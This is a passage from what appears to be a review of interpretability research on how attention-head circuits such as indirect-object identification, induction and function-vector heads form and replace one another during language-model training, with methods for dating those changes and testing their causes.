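Gao and Gao conclude that copying comes first, then withholding, then retrieval by category, though neither model shows the full sequence. It makes sense for copying to come before withholding, since a model that can't copy has nothing to withhold. In the 7B model, both were already present at the first checkpoint, and the 1B model never developed retrieval by category. Earlier checkpoints of the 7B model could show whether copying came before withholding there too.

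The evidence for the last stage is also thinner than for the second. Each checkpoint was tested on 30 prompts. On prompts without a repeated label, the 1B model still gave one 60% of the time (18 of 30) at the third checkpoint and 13% of the time (4 of 30) at the fourth. The 7B model got 67% of such prompts right (20 of 30) at 630 billion tokens. If chance is one half, a model that guesses would do at least this well about 5% of the time.

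Gao and Gao also tested Pythia-1.4B at six checkpoints, but it performed at chance at all of them, so the results provide no evidence about the order. The model may be too small, since OLMo 2 1B never learned to retrieve by category even with 4,000 billion tokens. Pythia's training may also have been too short, because it ended at 300 billion tokens and OLMo 2 1B began to withhold labels only after 315 billion.

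These measurements mostly track the model's answers, and the roles of the heads are taken from Qwen. One ablation suggests that those roles can change during training. Early in the 7B model's training, removing 16 duplicate-token heads made the model give labels more often when none had repeated. By the end, removing them had the opposite effect, as it does in Qwen. This change resembles the reversal at the second "John" in Pythia, but it happened in a model that could already copy repeated labels.

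### How far algorithm stability extends

The Pythia and OLMo 2 studies both show that a model can change a lot internally while its performance stays steady. Their results also fit the idea that an algorithm is more stable than the heads that carry it out. Gao and Gao found much the same in-context learning circuit in finished models from three developers, with different heads in each role. They separate the parts of the circuit that attention makes unavoidable, such as reading stored information through a label's keys, from the parts that training could have built differently. The same distinction would be useful across checkpoints, because only the parts that could have been different can provide evidence of stability.

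Pythia's ratios cover training on one data mix up to 300 billion tokens. The necessity of OLMo 2 1B's IOI circuit also held up throughout its main stage, which was 13 times as long, and fell only when the data and the learning rate changed. It is therefore reasonable to extend the Pythia conclusion to longer training of the same kind, but much less safe to extend it to a final stage on curated data.

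Neither OLMo 2 study sorted heads into types or measured the three ratios, so this isn't a direct contradiction. Measuring the ratios at OLMo 2 1B's last main-stage checkpoint and after both anneals would take only three rounds of path patching through the circuit. If the ratios stayed level, the IOI algorithm probably survived and spread over more heads. If they fell, that would be the first clear case of a language model changing how it does IOI after the circuit had formed.

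## Dating the point at which a new circuit takes over

Near the end of Pythia-160m's training, one successor head lost its behaviour while another grew stronger. The second head may have taken over from the first. A takeover involves several changes that can happen thousands of steps apart, so a single date means little unless the reader knows which change it refers to.

### Four dates for one takeover

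| Date | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| The new pattern appears | The new heads' attention scores pass a fixed threshold |
| The new heads become causally necessary | Removing them does more harm than removing control heads |
| Behaviour changes | The model starts to prefer the new mechanism's answer |
| The old mechanism stops mattering | Removing the old heads has no more effect than removing control heads |

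Barez and colleagues describe an extreme case called grokking, in small networks that learn modular arithmetic, such as adding hours on a clock. The network memorizes its training examples early but answers new ones correctly only much later. In between, a general circuit grows gradually while the network still relies on memorized answers. Accuracy on new examples jumps only when the general circuit dominates, so a plot of that accuracy would make the whole change appear to happen at the jump.

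In language models, too, an attention pattern can form before the related behaviour improves. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a model that fills in hidden words. Some of its heads began to attend along grammatical relations between words during a sharp drop in the loss, and BERT's accuracy on difficult grammatical examples improved only afterwards.

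Causal necessity is the hardest of the four to date, because redundant heads can hide each other's effects. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer model to label images of handwritten characters from two labelled examples. Removing any one second-layer head except the strongest hardly changed the model's near-perfect accuracy, and removing the strongest lowered it by only a point or two. Yet the model still reached about 98% with only the strongest head in that layer left on. Removing one head at a time would make none of these heads look necessary, so it's worth also testing each head with the others turned off.

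In the same model, an old mechanism stopped mattering. Singh and colleagues removed the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output while keeping the second layer's attention patterns and values unchanged. At early checkpoints, this direct contribution helped lower the loss. By the end of training, removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

### Finding the crossing

A takeover is easiest to date on prompts where the old and new mechanisms predict different tokens. Suppose the old heads copy the token that followed the first occurrence of A, and the new heads copy the token that followed the most recent previous occurrence. On "A B … A", both predict B, so the answer stays the same through the takeover, and either set of heads can produce it without the other. On "A B … A C … A", the old heads predict B and the new heads predict C.

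1. Write prompts of the second kind and divide them into a selection set and a test set.
2. On the selection set, choose the old heads at an early checkpoint and the new heads at a late one. Keep both sets fixed from then on.
3. At every checkpoint, measure *D* on the test set, where *D* is the logit of the new answer minus the logit of the old one.
4. Remove each set of heads as a group, using the same kind of ablation for both, and do the same with layer-matched control groups.
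5. Find the last checkpoint at which the old heads have the larger effect and the first at which the new heads do. The crossing lies between them.

The two effects are

old push = *D* without the old heads − *D* in the intact model

new push = *D* in the intact model − *D* without the new heads

In the invented results below, removing control heads never changes *D* by more than 0.2, and an attention score of 0.3 counts as the new pattern.

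| Step | New heads' attention score | *D*, intact | Old push | New push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | −1.5 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.35 | −1.6 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 3,000 | 0.60 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 4,000 | 0.70 | +0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.72 | +1.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 6,000 | 0.75 | +2.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 |

The pattern appears between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the new heads become necessary between 2,000 and 3,000. The crossing and the change in behaviour both fall between 3,000 and 4,000, which would be 6.3 to 8.4 billion tokens at Pythia's batch size. The old heads stop mattering between 5,000 and 6,000, so the whole takeover lasts between 3,000 and 5,000 steps.

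The new circuit's push minus the old circuit's push is −0.6 at step 3,000 and +0.6 at step 4,000. A straight line between these checkpoints would put the crossing at step 3,500, but attention heads often don't change steadily. Noise can also widen the interval. If each difference has a margin of error of 0.8, neither is clearly different from zero. The nearest checkpoints with clear differences are at steps 2,000 and 5,000, so the reported interval should run from step 2,000 to step 5,000.

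The crossing and the change in behaviour coincide here only because the two sets of heads account for nearly all of *D*. If other components added 0.8 to *D* at every checkpoint, the model would prefer C by step 3,000, when the old heads still had the larger effect. Fixing the two sets in advance can also hide heads that matter only in the middle of the takeover. A checkpoint where *D* is large but both pushes are small would suggest such heads.

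Two successor heads predict the same next item on every prompt, so no prompt can tell them apart. The researcher instead has to remove each head alone and both together. If removing both does far more damage than the two separate removals combined, each head can compensate for the loss of the other, and the date when either became necessary means little.

### The below-chance dip in Pythia

IOI prompts meet the requirement for different answers, since copying the repeated name gives "John" and the mature circuit gives "Mary". The dip that Dahiya and Blondin found in Pythia, where accuracy falls below one half before it recovers, is therefore a takeover that shows in behaviour. In the official 160M model, they traced the head that does most to suppress "John" at the end of training, L8H9, back through earlier checkpoints:

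| Step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct effect on the logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The attention pattern appeared between steps 2,000 and 3,000, as accuracy began to recover. By step 3,000, attention had reached 91% of its final value, but the head's effect on the logit only 22%. Over the next 2,000 steps, attention fell while the effect more than tripled. Anyone tracking only attention would put the end of the head's formation much too early.

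The date of the behavioural change also depends on the prompts. With two-token names, the model preferred the right name on 7.5% of prompts at step 2,000. By step 3,000 the suppressing head had begun to attend to the repeated name, but the figure was still only 26.7%. It reached 93.3% by the end of training.

Dahiya and Blondin checked whether the early head was just a weak version of the mature one. Multiplying its output by 16 at step 2,000 only raised the logit difference from −0.75 to −0.54, so the model still preferred the wrong name. Giving the head its final weights raised the difference to +0.85. The head therefore had to learn a different computation. As a control, they transplanted the final weights of eight randomly chosen heads, which closed between −5% and 11% of the gap to the final logit difference across the three model sizes, compared with 35% to 68% for the suppressing head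 alone.

To compare copying and suppression on one scale, they used another 160M model with checkpoints every 50 steps. They took fixed sets of 12 copying heads and 15 suppressing heads, then replaced each set's output with its output on a prompt that had a different name in place of the first "John". The copying heads were reliably harmful from step 1,800, and the suppressing heads were reliably helpful from step 6,000. Accuracy was lowest at step 2,850.

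Both dates are imprecise. Step 1,800 was the earliest checkpoint in the comparison, so the harm could have begun before it. "Reliable" means that the confidence interval excludes zero, so a larger set of prompts might well have given an earlier date for suppression. This run has the best time resolution, but its evidence about which heads were doing the copying is weaker than in the official 160M model. Replacing the copying heads raised the logit difference by 0.319, but replacing one of 200 control sets, matched for attention and output, raised it by 0.316. In the official 160M model, the figures were 1.092 for the copying heads and 0.056 for the best control set.

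In the official model, the old mechanism's copying heads went from harmful to helpful later in training. A plausible reason is that copying names becomes useful once other heads suppress the repeated name. L4H6, the head that later stopped copying names, was one of these copying heads at step 2,000 and among the five heads that pushed the model hardest towards the wrong name.

In the nine other 160M runs with the dip, the lowest accuracy ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%. In two GPT-2 models from Stanford, replacing the head that would later do the suppressing changed the logit difference by about 0.002 at step 1,500. Replacing it at the end of training lowered the difference by 1.9 in one run and 1.5 in the other. The suppressing head was different in each run, so the order of events seems to be more repeatable than the heads involved.

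### Transplanting later attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether new attention patterns could explain why an ability appears suddenly. They compared the first successful checkpoint with the one saved just before it in their 50 small Pythia runs, which covered five model sizes with ten seeds each.

They ran one prompt through the later checkpoint and saved every head's attention pattern. Then they ran the prompt through the earlier checkpoint, replacing one head's pattern at a time:

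normal output = earlier pattern × earlier values

output after the transplant = later pattern × earlier values

The rest of the earlier model processed this output as usual, and the researchers recorded how much the probability of the right token rose. They ranked the heads by this increase and transplanted the patterns of the top 16 together, which recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. Transplanting fewer patterns recovered less, so the improvement depended on several heads.

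The analysis covered four tasks, which were copying a string, completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list and identifying the indirect object of a sentence (IOI). For copying, the top heads included one that had begun to attend to the previous token and another that attended to the token to copy. For IOI, one head shifted most of its attention from "John" to "Mary".

The seed affected when a run succeeded and, in smaller models, whether it succeeded at all. On the copying task, all ten runs at 160M and at 410M succeeded by the end of training, but some runs of the smaller models never did.

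The transplant shows that the earlier model's values and output weights were already close to sufficient, and that it mainly lacked the right attention patterns. However, the later patterns depend on the whole later model, including any changes in the layers below, so transplanting them doesn't identify which weights changed. For example, an induction head's new pattern might depend entirely on a previous-token head that had just formed. Moving each head's query and key weights separately from its value and output weights would help identify which weights mattered. Repeating the pattern transplant at still earlier checkpoints would show when the values and output weights became good enough to make use of the later patterns.

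Baherwani and colleagues used one prompt at a time because different prompts for the same task gave different dates. When they compared the top 16 heads for pairs of copying prompts in seven runs of Pythia-410M, the two sets shared between 2 and 10 heads, about 6 on average. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.23, compared with 0.05 for random sets, though in one run the overlap was barely above chance. Most of the heads found with one prompt were not in the top 16 for another, so the heads that explain success on a single prompt are only a rough guide to the heads behind the ability.

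They also excluded attention sinks by discarding any head whose attention to the first token rose at every position between the two checkpoints. Judging from their figures for random overlap, this removed about 120 to 270 of the model's 384 heads, depending on the run. Many of the heads with the largest effects behaved like sinks, especially at early checkpoints, so growing sinks may have contributed to the new ability in a way the top 16 don't capture. Transplanting 16 random non-sink patterns would be a useful control, because the researchers chose the top heads for their effect on the same prompt.

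Their results for IOI show how much the definition of success matters, since a run can have a clear date by one definition and none by another. They count a success only if "Mary" is the most likely of all tokens, and most runs at about the size of GPT-2 small fail that test. Dahiya and Blondin ask only whether "Mary" is more likely than "John", and by that test Pythia-160M does very well by the end of training. At step 2,000, the model's most likely token was neither name on 98.7% of prompts.

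### Induction heads that come to carry task information

A takeover can also happen inside a single head. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task a prompt demonstrates. Their prompts give ten worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and then the first word of a new pair for the model to complete.

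To score a head, they average its output over intact prompts for a task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and insert the average output:

function-vector score = probability of the right answer with the average output inserted − probability without it

If inserting the output raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.12, the score is 0.07. The score is averaged over 37 tasks, with 100 prompts for each.

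In seven Pythia models, induction scores rose sharply around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens. Function-vector scores began to rise around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and kept rising until the end of training. Many heads with high final function-vector scores first had induction scores as high as those of ordinary induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

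Both dates are approximate because they come from only eight checkpoints. The one-way pattern follows partly from the timing. Function-vector scores were low until about step 16,000, so no head could have started as a function-vector head and then joined the first wave of induction heads.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for why a head's induction score falls during training. Induction may be a stepping stone, which the head stops doing once it learns something more useful. Or the head may keep doing induction and add another function, which spreads out its attention and lowers its score. They favour the first explanation because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt performance a lot. But they acknowledge that it doesn't explain heads that scored low on induction throughout training.

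Removing the same head on two kinds of text at each checkpoint would help show whether it has switched from induction to handling task information or now does both. Repeated random tokens test induction. Prompts with worked examples test task information, because the right answer doesn't appear anywhere in them for the head to copy. The head has switched functions if removing it stops mattering on random tokens, and has added one if removing it keeps mattering on both kinds of text.

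Function-vector heads may also have taken over from induction heads. Accuracy on these tasks began to improve when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did. But in the finished models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads with low function-vector scores did about as little damage as removing random heads. Induction heads could have supported the early improvement and then become less important, but ablations in finished models can't date that change. When Yin and Steinhardt measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens instead of accuracy, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. New heads may therefore take over one task while the old heads remain more important for another.

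### Changing training to test a cause

If a head's score and the model's accuracy both rise between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the head may have caused the improvement. But the model has also seen twice as much text by step 2,000, and many other things will have changed. Barez and colleagues point out that several kinds of head specialize within the same stretch of training. They also note that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it then, not that the ability first arose because the head formed. To test whether it did, researchers have to change the training itself.

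The architectural change that Olsson and colleagues made to the keys is one such test. It affected whether and when models got better at predicting from context, which a coincidence in timing would not explain. But the change could also have helped models use neighbouring tokens in ways other than induction.

Chen and colleagues suppressed BERT's grammatical attention during training. Barez and colleagues report that this delayed the grammatical ability that normally follows the attention pattern. That is good evidence that the pattern contributes to the ability. However, Singh and colleagues note that such interventions mostly work by adding a penalty to the training loss, which can also affect other parts of the model.

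Singh and colleagues intervened more directly, with a method they call clamping. They held chosen activations at fixed or computed values from the start of training and let the model learn everything else. In a version of their model with one second-layer head, they supplied different parts of the induction circuit:

| Supplied from the start | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Abruptly, over about 200,000 iterations |
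| The previous-token attention pattern | Abruptly, in much the same way |
| All of the first layer's work | More sharply, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | After a short plateau, over about 50,000 iterations |
| All the work of finding the right label | Smoothly |
| The first layer's work and copying | Almost smoothly |

They conclude that the abrupt change comes from three parts that depend on each other: the first layer's work, the matching of queries to keys, and copying. Each part improves fairly smoothly when the model already has the other two. Copying affected the timing, although earlier work had mostly treated it as easy. Increasing the number of possible labels slowed copying but not matching, while increasing the number of image classes slowed matching but not copying. Both changes delayed the induction circuit, and head scores alone would not have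 distinguished the two causes.

In the second row of the table, the model had a perfect previous-token pattern from the start, yet the loss still fell abruptly. So when a checkpoint study finds that a previous-token score rises as the loss improves, this isn't enough to show that one caused the other. Supplying everything the model needed to attend to the right label did make learning smooth, which fits the results of Baherwani and colleagues' transplants.

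Baherwani and colleagues also biased attention during training on synthetic tasks. In one task, each output bit depended on 8 of 16 input bits. A model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but with its attention biased towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000. The right positions never changed in this task, whereas an induction head's target depends on the content of the text, so the bottleneck might be different for induction heads.

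Singh and colleagues' model also shows why blocking a particular head can be a poor test of whether it causes an ability. When they trained the model with only one of its eight second-layer heads active at a time, each head learned the task, though more slowly than all eight together. The head that became strongest in the full model was also the fastest alone. If a researcher removed that head throughout training, another would probably take its place, and the model would still learn the task, but later. A delay is therefore expected even if the head causes the ability in the normal run.

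In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a still simpler model, with two attention layers of one head each, to match items to labels. They proved that, under idealized conditions, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways. Three of these make up the induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the matching label, and the third outputs that label. When they let only these three change, the induction head still formed, slightly sooner than without this restriction, so its formation did not depend on the other 16.

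They also proved that the three parameters emerge in a fixed order and that the total time grows with the square of the context length. That timing shouldn't be applied to language models, because in the formula fitted to 35 GPT-2-style and Pythia models, longer contexts reduce the number of steps before induction heads begin to form. This is probably because the toy model makes one prediction per sequence, while a language model makes one at every position and so learns more from a longer text.

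A practical test for a larger model is to fork a training run, which means continuing it several times from one checkpoint with a single difference between the copies. For the dip in Pythia-160M, a researcher could start at step 2,000 and train three copies to step 6,000: one unchanged, one with the suppressing head's output held at its average, and one with the same change made to a control head from the same layer. Each copy would train on 8.4 billion tokens. Baherwani and colleagues say that Pythia's original training data is no longer available, so all three copies would have to use other text. The comparison would be of little use unless the unchanged copy still recovered normally. If only the copy without the suppressing head recovered late, the head's formation would be a cause of the recovery. If all three recovered together, other heads could do the same job in time, and scoring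 every head in the second copy would show which ones.
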